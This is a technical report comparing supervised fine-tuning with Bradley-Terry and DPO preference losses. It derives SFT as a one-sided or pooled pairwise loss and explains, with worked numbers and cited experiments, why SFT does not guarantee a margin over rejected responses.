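# Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses as a Bradley-Terry loss, and why it does not enforce a margin over rejected responses

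## Background: learning from good answers and learning from comparisons

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text, show it prompts with responses they approve of, and adjust its parameters to make those responses more probable. The approved responses often come from comparisons, in which a judge reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. SFT trains on the preferred answer and discards the rejected one. Other methods keep both and train on the difference between them, usually using a statistical model of contests called the Bradley-Terry model. Each kind of training reduces a quantity called a loss, and the two losses differ by little more than one term, which contains the rejected answer.

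In this report, x denotes a prompt and y a response. In each pair, y_w is the preferred response (w for "winner") and y_l is the rejected response (l for "loser"). The model is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces y given x. All logarithms are natural.

### A response and its probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a response of T tokens,

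log π(y|x) = sum over t = 1, …, T of log π(token t | x, tokens before t)

These numbers are very small for any response of ordinary length. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and a log-probability of −69.3. Even at 0.9 per token, the model would produce this exact text only about once in 38,000 attempts. A good response can be this improbable because most questions have a vast number of acceptable answers, many of them rewordings of one another, and all of them share a total probability of one. Practitioners therefore work with log-probabilities and look mainly at the differences between them. A difference of 5 means that one response is about 148 times as probable as the other, however improbable both are.

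### The loss of supervised fine-tuning

For a single preferred response, the SFT loss is

L_SFT = −log π(y_w|x)

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the field, points out that this is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The main difference is that they mask the tokens of the prompt, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict users' questions. Some versions also divide by the number of tokens, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) does, which changes how much long and short responses count against each other.

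Suppose training raises the probability of every token in the 100-token response from 0.5 to 0.6. The loss, which does not depend on the rejected response y_l, drops from 69.3 to 51.1. The response becomes about 80 million times as probable, but its probability is still only 6.5 × 10⁻²³.

The oldest way to choose preferred responses is to have people judge them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two model-written responses and a label for the one that a human preferred. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now consist of responses that a strong model has rated, a practice that began with the UltraFeedback dataset. For the open model Olmo 3, the developers used model size as a rough substitute for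 judging the responses. They took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

Developers can also get good responses for SFT by filtering a model's samples. In rejection sampling, they draw many responses per prompt from the current model (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), score them with a separate reward model, and run SFT on the best. In mathematics the filter can be simpler. The variant in *DeepSeekMath* keeps the sampled solutions whose final answer is correct. Such filtering leaves unused responses, any of which could serve as the rejected response y_l.

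For methods that use rejected responses, the source of those responses also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says they can come from the same model, an earlier checkpoint of it, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. It warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a model about format and coarse refusals but little about subtle truthfulness.

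### The Bradley-Terry model

A comparison shows which of two answers is better but not how good either one is, so a method that learns from comparisons has to infer a score for each answer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the standard model for doing this to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess ratings in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. The model gives each competitor a positive strength s, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). For example, a competitor of strength 3 beats a competitor of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

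For responses it is more convenient to use the logarithm of the strength, which can be any real number. Call it the score, or reward, r. The probability that y_w beats y_l is then

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit the scores, one makes the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising

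L_BT = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the model assigns the observed preference a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A difference of 4 reduces the loss to 0.02, and larger differences reduce it only slightly more.

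Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102 and 101. The difference is still 1, so the loss is still 0.31. In the fraction above, adding 100 multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator by exp(100), which cancels. The added constant can differ between prompts, because a judge only compares answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show in a lemma that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences. We therefore can't tell from a score of 2 alone whether a response is good.

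The derivative of the loss has the same symmetry, so a small training step pushes r_w up and r_l down equally hard. The size of the push is 1 − sigmoid(r_w − r_l), the probability the model gives to the wrong verdict. It is 0.27 in the example and shrinks as the gap between the scores widens. L_BT is called a pairwise loss because it contains the scores of both responses and falls as their difference grows.

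The Bradley-Terry model makes strong assumptions about judges. It assigns each response a single number and requires odds to multiply, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one. Real judges may not behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems to be how people use it.

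### Direct preference optimization and the implicit reward

The classical way to use these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of it from before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model.

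It begins with the RLHF objective, which is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The average is over responses that the model produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over these responses. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. With some rearrangement the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and a reweighted version of the reference model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is the reweighted reference itself:

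π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Nobody can compute this sum in practice because there are too many possible responses.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

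r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

This is the implicit reward. Any model that differs from its reference model can be read as optimal for some reward function, and the formula recovers that function from the change in log-probabilities. The awkward term, β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt.

The last step puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training in place of π*. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

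L_DPO = −log sigmoid( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The cancellation requires both responses, because a loss that contained only the reward of y_w would have no second β log Z(x) term to subtract.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −70 to y_w and −68 to y_l. After some training, these become −65 and −69. The preferred response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 1, so the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.1, each plus the unknown prompt term. Their difference is 0.6, and the loss is 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start.

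SFT on preferred responses often supplies the reference model for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the pairs when it is available. Otherwise, they train a substitute by maximising the likelihood of the preferred responses, which is the same as minimising the SFT loss above. Many pipelines therefore apply SFT first and the pairwise loss second, which raises the question of how much is left for the pairwise loss to do after SFT.

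### Two ways to measure the margin

The margin is the quantity that tells whether a model favours the preferred response, and by how much:

margin = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

This is the raw margin. It is positive when the model is more likely to produce y_w than y_l. One can also measure it relative to the reference model, by subtracting the margin that the reference model had:

relative margin = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

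The DPO loss is −log sigmoid(β × relative margin). In the example, the raw margin went from −2 to 4 and the relative margin from 0 to 6. Because the reference model is frozen, the two margins always change by the same amount during training and differ only in their zero point.

That disagreement can be large. Suppose the reference model starts with a margin of −10 and training improves it to −4. The relative margin is 6 and the DPO loss is 0.44, as before, yet the model is still about 55 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, regard the raw margin as the more practical measure, because people sample responses from the model itself and not from its ratio to the reference. They also show that if a share α of raters prefers y_w, perfect training would give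 a raw margin equal to the reference model's margin plus (1/β) × log[α/(1 − α)]. With β at 0.1 and three in four raters preferring y_w, training would add about 11 to the margin. If the reference model's margin is below −11, the model would still favor the rejected response after perfect training.

One weakness of the raw margin is that it depends on response length. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer. If each token has probability 0.5, 100 extra tokens in the preferred response reduce the margin by about 69 nats, regardless of the answer's quality. Averaging over tokens instead of summing reduces this effect, but the result no longer corresponds to a distribution that anyone knows how to sample from. The change in the margin is a safer measure of what training does to a given pair than its level, because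 the lengths stay fixed and most of the length effect cancels.

### The open question

SFT raises log π(y_w|x) by design, but the loss does not determine whether log π(y_l|x) falls, or by how much. Probabilities sum to one, so the other responses must together give up whatever probability y_w gains. But in the earlier example, y_w became 80 million times as probable while the others fell by a total of only 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and this constraint does not determine which of them became less probable. The responses also share the model's parameters, so a change that makes one polite, well-formed answer more probable may also raise the probability of a similar answer that a judge rejected.

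Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses only and saw the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected responses rise together. A pairwise loss also has a limitation, because it constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, warns that under DPO the probability of the preferred response can fall while the margin grows.

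Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of y_w by 5. The SFT loss falls by 5, whatever happens to y_l, but the change in the margin depends on both responses. If the log-probability of y_l falls by 1, the margin grows by 6. If it stays the same, the margin grows by 5. If it also rises by 5, the margin does not change. If it rises by 7, the margin shrinks by 2, so the model favours the rejected response over the preferred one more than it did before training.

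## From the Bradley-Terry loss to supervised fine-tuning

The Bradley-Terry loss becomes almost identical to the SFT loss if we score each response by its log-probability and replace the rejected response's score with a suitable constant.

### Replacing the rejected score with a constant

Leave the reference model out for now and let the score of a response be log π(y|x). The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is then

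−log sigmoid( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) )

and the quantity inside the sigmoid is the raw margin. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, come close to stating the reduction. They point out that, without the reference model, the difference inside DPO's sigmoid is just one SFT loss subtracted from another, and that ordinary SFT lacks only the loss on the rejected response. (Their formula for DPO's gradient divides by this difference, reference terms included. It would be infinite at the start of training, when the difference is zero, but the point about the loss does not depend on it.)

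Now write p for π(y_w|x) and set the rejected response's score to 0. Since sigmoid(log p) = 1/(1 + 1/p) = p/(1 + p), the result is

L_one-sided = −log sigmoid(log p) = −log p + log(1 + p)

This is the one-sided loss. Its first term is the SFT loss. The second term is between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69) because p is between 0 and 1. For the 100-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token, the second term is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

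The two losses also produce nearly the same training steps. The gradient weight, meaning how fast the loss falls as log p rises, is 1 for SFT and 1/(1 + p) for the one-sided loss.

| p | SFT loss | One-sided loss | SFT weight | One-sided weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.398 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.615 | 1 | 0.990 |
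| 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 69.3 | 69.3 | 1 | 1.000 |

The logarithm keeps the SFT weight at 1. Lambert notes, in discussing reward models, that maximising the average probability of the data differs from maximising its average log-probability. In SFT, maximising the probability p itself would give each response a gradient weight of p, so a response with a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹ would have practically no effect on the model.

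A score of 0 is an odd choice for the opponent because a log-probability of 0 means the model would generate that response with probability 1. The preferred response can at best tie with it, so the one-sided loss never falls below log 2.

A different constant c gives a different loss, with gradient weight e^c / (e^c + p). This weight is close to 1 when c is well above log p, one half when c equals log p, and close to zero when c is far below log p. Replacing the rejected response with a constant therefore gives SFT only when the constant is high enough.

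Fan, Hong and colleagues (2024) use this freedom in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their training data contain no rejected responses, and their Bradley-Terry loss compares models instead. It trains the model to give each response a higher score than several existing chat models do. The score is the average log-probability per token, and the chat models' average score replaces the constant. If the model in training gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the chat models give it 0.7, the gradient weight is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 0.58 of the SFT weight. If the chat models give it only 0.2, the weight drops to 0.29. The method thus gives less weight to responses that the chat models assign low probability, on the assumption that these are likely to be of low quality. On a leaderboard of six benchmarks, it beat SFT by 1.6 to 2.2 points when the training data came from the OpenHermes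 dataset, and by 0.2 to 0.5 points with the other two datasets. The choice of constant can therefore affect performance, even though the constant contains no information about y_l.

The approximation to SFT depends on scoring whole responses, so averaging over tokens also weakens it. A typical per-token probability is not tiny. With a constant of 0 and a probability of 0.5 per token, for example, the weight is 0.67 times the SFT weight.

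### Keeping the reference model

DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training. Suppose we keep this score for the preferred response and set the rejected response's to 0. The loss is

−log sigmoid( β log [p / π_ref(y_w|x)] )

At the start of training, p equals π_ref(y_w|x), so the loss is log 2 and its gradient weight is β/2. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, training raised the log-probability of y_w from −70 to −65. The loss is then 0.47 and the weight is 0.38β. If the log-probability reached −20, the loss would be 0.007 and the weight 0.007β, so this response would have almost no further effect on training. At the same point, the SFT loss is 20 and its gradient weight is still 1.

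The loss has saturated, and it is no longer SFT. With β at 1 it would be the case in which c equals the preferred response's own starting log-probability, so the imaginary rival starts level with y_w and soon falls behind. (The formula above simply omits the prompt term β log Z(x), which no longer cancels.)

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UFT*, propose replacing SFT with a loss of this type, (sigmoid(β log [p/π_ref(y_w|x)]) − 1)². They argue that it does the same job as SFT because both losses push p upwards without limit. Both do always push p upwards, but the squared loss saturates too. This may hardly have mattered in their experiments, because they set β to 0.01. At that value, a gain of 50 in log-probability lowers the gradient weight only from 0.25β to 0.18β. The results were close to those of SFT. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 30.1 on one set of six benchmarks,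 against 29.9 for SFT, and 64.3 on another set of six, against 63.2. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly behind SFT on one set and slightly ahead on the other.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tests the missing term more directly by multiplying the rejected response's part of the DPO loss by a number γ. At γ = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and at γ = 0 it is the one-sided loss with the reference model kept. In experiments on mathematics problems, held-out accuracy levelled off at 66% with γ = 0 and reached about 99% with a small penalty on the rejected response (γ = 0.25). The γ = 0 loss saturates, however, so the 66% does not measure SFT, whose gradient weight would have stayed at 1.

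### A contest against all other responses

There is also an exact way to write SFT as a Bradley-Terry loss. All responses other than y_w have a combined probability of 1 − p. Treat them as a single competitor with that strength. The probability that y_w beats it is p / (p + 1 − p), which is p, and therefore

−log p = −log sigmoid( log p − log(1 − p) )

*ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives the identity inside the logarithm, p = sigmoid(log [p/(1 − p)]), and builds a training method on it. The identity means that SFT compares the preferred response with everything else the model could have written. It also explains why the constant 0 worked so well. When p is tiny, all the other responses together have a probability of almost 1, and so a score of almost 0.

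Hong and colleagues argue from the usual cross-entropy form of the SFT loss that it has no mechanism for penalising rejected responses. The pooled form suggests a slightly weaker claim, that SFT does penalise y_l, but only as one member of an enormous pool and in proportion to its share of the pool's probability.

A simple model with a separate adjustable score for every possible response, and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores, shows how small that share is. One step of SFT with learning rate η would raise the score of y_w by η(1 − p), where p is the probability of y_w, and lower the score of every other response by η times its own probability. If y_l has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, its score falls by η × 10⁻³⁰. A pairwise loss on the same scores, with no reference model and β = 1, would lower it by η times the probability the model assigns to y_l being preferred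 to y_w.

In this imaginary model, each SFT step would widen the margin by η(1 − p + π(y_l|x)). Almost all of the change would come from the rise of y_w. This widening is not guaranteed in a real language model, because its responses share parameters.

Xu and colleagues work out the same contrast for a world with only two possible responses. Under SFT, the probability of y_l falls at the rate

2η π(y_l|x)² (1 − π(y_l|x))

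so a rejected response that is already improbable hardly falls any further. Under DPO, one factor of π(y_l|x) gives way to β × sigmoid(−β × margin), if we take a reference model that starts with both responses equally probable. With β at 0.1, DPO reduces a rejected response at probability 0.001 about 33 times as fast as SFT does. At probability 0.5, SFT is ten times as fast.

With two responses, the pooled opponent is y_l itself, so SFT is already a pairwise loss, and the two rates are identical if β is 1. The difference Xu and colleagues find in this setting therefore comes from β, not from the presence of a rejected response. They are still right that SFT lowers the probability of y_l only through normalisation, and this matters more in a real model, where y_l is a negligible part of the pool.

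The *ASFT* method adds a second comparison, in which y_l should lose to the pool of all other responses. The added loss is −log(1 − π(y_l|x)). Its gradient weight on log π(y_l|x) is π(y_l|x)/(1 − π(y_l|x)), which is again close to zero when π is the probability of a whole long response. Including the rejected response in the loss is therefore not enough to penalise it effectively; the loss also has to compare it with something of similar probability.

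### What each loss guarantees

The pooled form gives a bound on the margin. Let L be the SFT loss on one preferred response, so that p = e^(−L). The rejected response belongs to the pool and cannot be more probable than the pool as a whole, so its probability is at most 1 − p. Hence

margin ≥ log [p / (1 − p)] = −log(e^L − 1)

The right-hand side is positive when L is below log 2. In that case p is above one half, so y_w must be more probable than any other response, including y_l. When L is above log 2, the bound is negative and the margin may have either sign. At a loss of 69.3, the model might give nearly all its probability to the rejected response, which would make the margin about −69.3.

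A 100-token response has a loss below log 2 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 0.993. A model can reach that on a text it has memorised, or where the prompt leaves almost no choice of wording. For an open question with thousands of good answers, a model that gave more than half its probability to one of them would be a poor model, so the guarantee, though valid, rarely applies.

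For a pairwise loss, the calculation uses the same function. If the loss on a pair is ε, then the score of y_w minus the score of y_l is

−log(e^ε − 1)

and this is an equality, not a bound. A loss of 0.1 means a difference of 2.25, however long or improbable the responses are. If the scores are log-probabilities, this difference is the raw margin. In DPO it is β times the relative margin, so with β at 0.1 the margin has grown by 22.5 since the start of training, though it may still be negative.

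The average loss over a dataset gives less information about any one pair, but it still limits the number of failures. Every pair in which y_l scores at least as high as y_w has a loss of log 2 or more, so if the average loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of pairs can fail in this way. The corresponding calculation for SFT limits the share of preferred responses with a probability of one half or less, but it gives no information when the average loss is 69.3.

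Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* that the pairwise loss does not determine the level of p in the limit as the loss goes to zero. In that limit, the SFT loss requires the probability of y_w to go to 1 and that of y_l to go to 0, while the DPO loss requires the probability of y_l to go to 0 but does not require y_w to become probable.

Their example has three possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response was preferred to the second. A model with probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though it generates the preferred response less often than the reference model. Its SFT loss is 1.61, compared with 1.20 for the reference model. Minimizing the SFT loss would give probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

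Any advantage that Yin and colleagues' theorem suggests for SFT depends on reaching zero loss, where SFT guarantees a high probability for the preferred response and a low one for the rejected response. Developers do not train to zero loss on open-ended text, and when the loss is well above zero, the SFT guarantee disappears while the pairwise guarantee only weakens.

### Two models with the same SFT loss

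Two hypothetical models both give the preferred response to a prompt a probability of 0.2. Model A gives the rejected response a probability of 0.05, and model B gives it 0.6.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of y_w | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of y_l | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability of all other responses | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| SFT loss | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| One-sided loss | 1.792 | 1.792 |
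| Margin | 1.386 | −1.099 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.223 | 1.386 |
| Pairwise gradient weight | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Model A writes the preferred response four times as often as the rejected one, while model B writes the rejected response three times as often as the preferred one. A user would notice the difference within a few samples, but the SFT loss is 1.609 for both models. The pairwise loss is about six times as high for model B, and its gradient weight is nearly four times as large, so pairwise training would correct model B more strongly.

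Suppose further SFT raises p to 0.4 in model B, which lowers the SFT loss to 0.916. If all the added probability came from the rejected response, both responses now have probability 0.4. If it came from the other responses, the rejected response still has probability 0.6 and the margin is −0.41. The loss is the same either way. The developer can be sure from the loss alone that the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one only when p exceeds 0.5.

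Real responses are far less probable than in this example. If we multiply the probabilities of y_w and y_l by 10⁻³⁰ in both models, every margin and pairwise loss in the table stays the same. The two models' SFT losses remain equal but rise to 70.7, far above the threshold of log 2.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reward learning

Two other accounts connect SFT with learning a reward without starting from comparisons between responses. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) start from imitation. They look for a model whose behaviour is close to an expert's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. They can measure closeness with any f-divergence, a type of distance between distributions.

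They rewrite this as a problem with two layers. The inner layer finds the best model for a given reward, and it is exactly the RLHF objective, so its solution gives the implicit reward. The outer layer chooses the reward. If the distance is total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), the outer layer maximises

average reward of the expert's responses − β log Z(x)

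Substituting the implicit reward leaves β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaged over the expert's responses. The reference model is frozen, so training can change only log π(y|x), and maximising it is SFT. In DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels between the two responses. Here it cancels against the value of the inner problem, which combines the rewards of all possible responses, so the expert's response is again compared with all of them.

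The derivation uses a formula for total variation that is valid only while the reward stays between −1/2 and 1/2, and the proof does not show that it does. The weaker claim that a model trained by SFT has an implicit reward does not need this condition, because any model that differs from its reference has such a reward.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues use the same formula to motivate a lower SFT learning rate. The KL penalty reduces to a constant in the final objective, so it has no effect on the gradient, and they suggest the lower rate as a substitute. In their experiment, they cut the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and to 10⁻⁶ for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, then ran DPO with unchanged settings.

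They measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The lower learning rate raised the win rate by only 0.5 to 1 point after SFT alone. After DPO, it raised the win rate from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. But with SimPO, a pairwise method without a reference model, it lowered the Mistral model's win rate on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 22.6% to 14.9%.

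A lower learning rate can help for many reasons, so these gains are weak evidence for the theory. A second experiment tests it more closely by changing the loss. It uses a different distance, Pearson's χ², which makes the objective u − u²/4, where u is the log-ratio to the reference model plus a correction term. The objective peaks at u = 2 and falls as u increases further, so the reference model does constrain training. Models trained this way scored slightly worse than SFT models before DPO but slightly better after it, with 20.1% against 19.4% for Llama and 23.1% against 21.5% for Mistral.

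*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives the other account. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an expert's goal from examples of the expert's behaviour. Sun shows that SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, from the expert's distribution of responses to the model's. This divergence is an average over the expert's responses, so it is large when the model gives very low probability to one of them. The reverse KL averages over the model's responses instead, and is large when the model produces responses that the expert would not.

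Suppose the expert writes y_l 1% of the time. In the forward KL, the term for y_l is −0.02 for model A and −0.04 for model B. In the reverse KL, it is 0.08 for model A and 2.46 for model B. Sun calls the forward KL mass-covering and considers it better suited to closed-ended tasks. The reverse KL is harder to use because it requires samples from the model and an estimate of how likely the expert is to write them. Sun proposes training a second model, a discriminator, to supply that estimate.

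Both accounts assume that the responses come from an expert. A preferred response was only judged better than one other response, and if both were poor, SFT will teach the model to imitate the better of the two.

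## The view that supervised fine-tuning already does enough

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that y_w gains must come from other responses. If y_l loses some of its probability, the margin grows without an explicit penalty, and developers might gain more from improving their preferred responses than from changing their loss function. A short calculation supports the claim about the margin, and experiments with training data support the claim about preferred responses.

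### The gradient when every response has its own score

The calculation uses the simple model from the previous section, in which every possible response has its own adjustable score. Write s_w and s_l for the scores of y_w and y_l, and p_w and p_l for their probabilities. One SFT step with learning rate η widens the margin, s_w − s_l, by

η[(1 − p_w) + p_l]

This is always positive.

Here is one step with η = 1, for a prompt with only four possible answers:

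| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.434 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.217 |
| Third | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.261 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.088 |

The margin rises from −0.41 to 0.69. One step reverses the order of the two answers, although y_l does not appear in the loss. A second step takes p_w to 0.63.

In a real language model, the closest equivalents to these free scores are the logits, from which the model computes next-token probabilities. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) derives the same gradient for them and proves that the SFT loss is convex in the logits, which rules out false minima where training could stall. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, lacks this property. In the paper's experiments, PPO's gradients grew as training lowered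 the probability of tokens with poor outcomes, until a built-in limit cut them off. This is a reason to prefer SFT to PPO, but not to pairwise losses in general, since the Bradley-Terry loss for two one-token answers, −log sigmoid(s_w − s_l), is also convex in the logits.

The scores of whole responses cannot be adjusted independently, because the responses share the model's parameters. Even so, some measurements are consistent with SFT lowering the probability of responses outside the training data. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked log-probabilities during SFT and found that those of ungrammatical responses fell steadily, while those of responses similar to the trained one rose at first and then declined. Ren attributes the falls to normalisation, which pushes down the probability of everything outside the training data. Yin and colleagues averaged log-probabilities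 over 500 code-preference examples and found that SFT raised the preferred response's log-probability throughout training, while DPO lowered it for both responses. Their result supports SFT as a way to raise p_w, but a rising p_w does not by itself show that the margin is growing.

### Where this is enough

The argument is strongest for classifiers and other tasks with few possible answers, where y_l holds a substantial share of the remaining probability. It also holds wherever training can raise p_w above one half, the threshold from the previous section. A one-word answer can pass that threshold in a few training steps. If a long answer passes it because the model has memorised the answer, the guarantee covers only the prompts in the training data.

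In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) to recognise descriptions of urinary tract infections by a fixed rule. SFT on 300 examples raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) from 0.63 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.97 for Mistral. Further training with DPO left Mistral at 0.97 and Llama at 0.95, but the difference from SFT was not statistically significant. DPO also needed two to four times as much computing time.

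However, SFT is not always enough, even when the task calls for a short answer. Savage and colleagues also had models decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message. SFT raised Llama's F1 score only from 0.55 to 0.58, and DPO then raised it to 0.74. Mistral also improved clearly with DPO, reaching 0.66. The researchers suggest that negative examples help a model recognise more complex patterns.

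That explanation is hard to accept for this task. The task has only two labels, so the correct label already identifies the wrong one, and the rejected answer adds no information. DPO ran after SFT, with its own search over learning rates and values of β, so the gain may come from how DPO trained the model rather than from information in the rejected labels. The study reports task scores but not margins, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

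### Where the downward push runs out

For long responses, SFT barely pushes y_l down, and the margin grows almost entirely because y_w rises. A defender of SFT could reasonably call that enough, but the push is too weak to offset any upward side effect that training on y_w has on y_l. Suppose y_l has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and shared parameters pass on to it 1% of the rise in s_w. Then y_l becomes more probable, because 0.01η is far larger than 10⁻³⁰η.

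Growth also slows once SFT has succeeded. With p_w at 0.99 and p_l at 0.001, a step adds only 0.011η to the margin.

A less obvious effect concerns the answers that SFT does not train on. In the table above, the third answer starts out four times as probable as the fourth, and after one step it is only three times as probable. In general, the gap between the scores of two untrained answers i and j changes by

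−η(p_i − p_j)

The more probable of the two receives the stronger push, so the gap shrinks. The rejected answer's lead over the fourth answer shrinks in the same way, from a ratio of 3 to about 2.5. These gaps determine what the model produces when it does not produce y_w, so a model that has learned to prefer a decent second choice to a bad one loses some of that preference.

### Adding a margin between untrained tokens

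Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, derive this shrinkage for tokens and propose a remedy. They prove that with free logits the gap moves towards zero but never changes sign, provided the learning rate is at most 2. They also show that shared parameters can break this rule in either direction. In their example, the trained token has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.3 and 0.2. With free logits, the gap between those two would shrink at a rate of 0.1. If the parameter behind the third logit has a larger effect than those behind the other two, the same loss widens the gap at a rate of 1.7.

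Their method, selective rank-preserving SFT, uses a reference model, as DPO does. At each position in the training text, it takes the ten tokens that the reference model considers most likely, leaving out the token that SFT is training. For each pair of these tokens, it adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

max(0, ρ × reference gap − current gap)

When ρ is 1, the penalty applies only if the gap is smaller than it was in the reference model.

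The closest earlier method, from *LP-SFT* (2026), uses a KL divergence to match the reference model's whole distribution over such tokens, so it penalises widening the gap between two tokens as well as shrinking it. Wang and colleagues prove that the minimum KL divergence needed to shrink a gap depends on the combined probability of the two tokens. Two unlikely tokens can therefore swap places with very little KL divergence.

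They compared the methods by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for one pass over UltraFeedback. They measured the gaps on 998 examples that they had kept out of training:

| | Starting model | Plain SFT | SFT with distribution matching | SFT with margin penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shrinkage of gaps | 0 | 0.600 | 0.268 | 0.110 |
| Pairs in reversed order | 0 | 15.4% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
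| MATH-500, single attempt | 48.1% | 28.0% | 49.6% | 54.6% |
| Average of code benchmarks | 58.9% | 56.0% | 65.9% | 69.5% |

If the logits were free parameters, plain SFT would never reverse a pair, so the 15.4% of pairs reversed under it are direct evidence that shared parameters matter in practice. Plain SFT also lowered the model's mathematics score by 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it does enough. The margin penalty's lead in average scores held across three random seeds. On six other models of at most 4 billion parameters, the penalty beat distribution matching in 18 of 24 comparisons, including 11 of 12 on code.

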